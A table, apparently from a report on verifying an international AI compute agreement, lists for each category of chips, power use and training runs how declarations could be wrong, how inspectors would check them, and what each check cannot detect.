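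| Chips at a declared site | Too many while negotiators are setting a cap, too few afterwards | Random racks checked against the register, with access to every room | Chips moved out before inspectors arrive |
| Chips made in China | The factory understates how many of its chips work | Inspectors count chips after testing and packaging | Chips made before the agreement |
| Imported chips | Smuggled chips are missing | Sellers' records and the exporting countries' customs data | The number smuggled, which outside estimates put anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
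| Retired chips | The operator is still running them | Inspectors witness their destruction | Chips scrapped before the agreement |
| Computing rented abroad | Neither country reports it | Customer records from cloud companies in the host country | Customers hidden behind front companies |
| Electricity use | Some chips are on an unmetered line, or someone has edited the readings | A jointly controlled meter, tested against a known load | What the chips were computing |
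| Training runs | A run is missing, or the operator understates its size | Random parts of the run repeated, and the total compared with metered power | Runs at undeclared sites |
| National total in EFLOPS | The number format or coverage has changed | The total recalculated from the register, in FP16 | How much past growth came from counting older chips |
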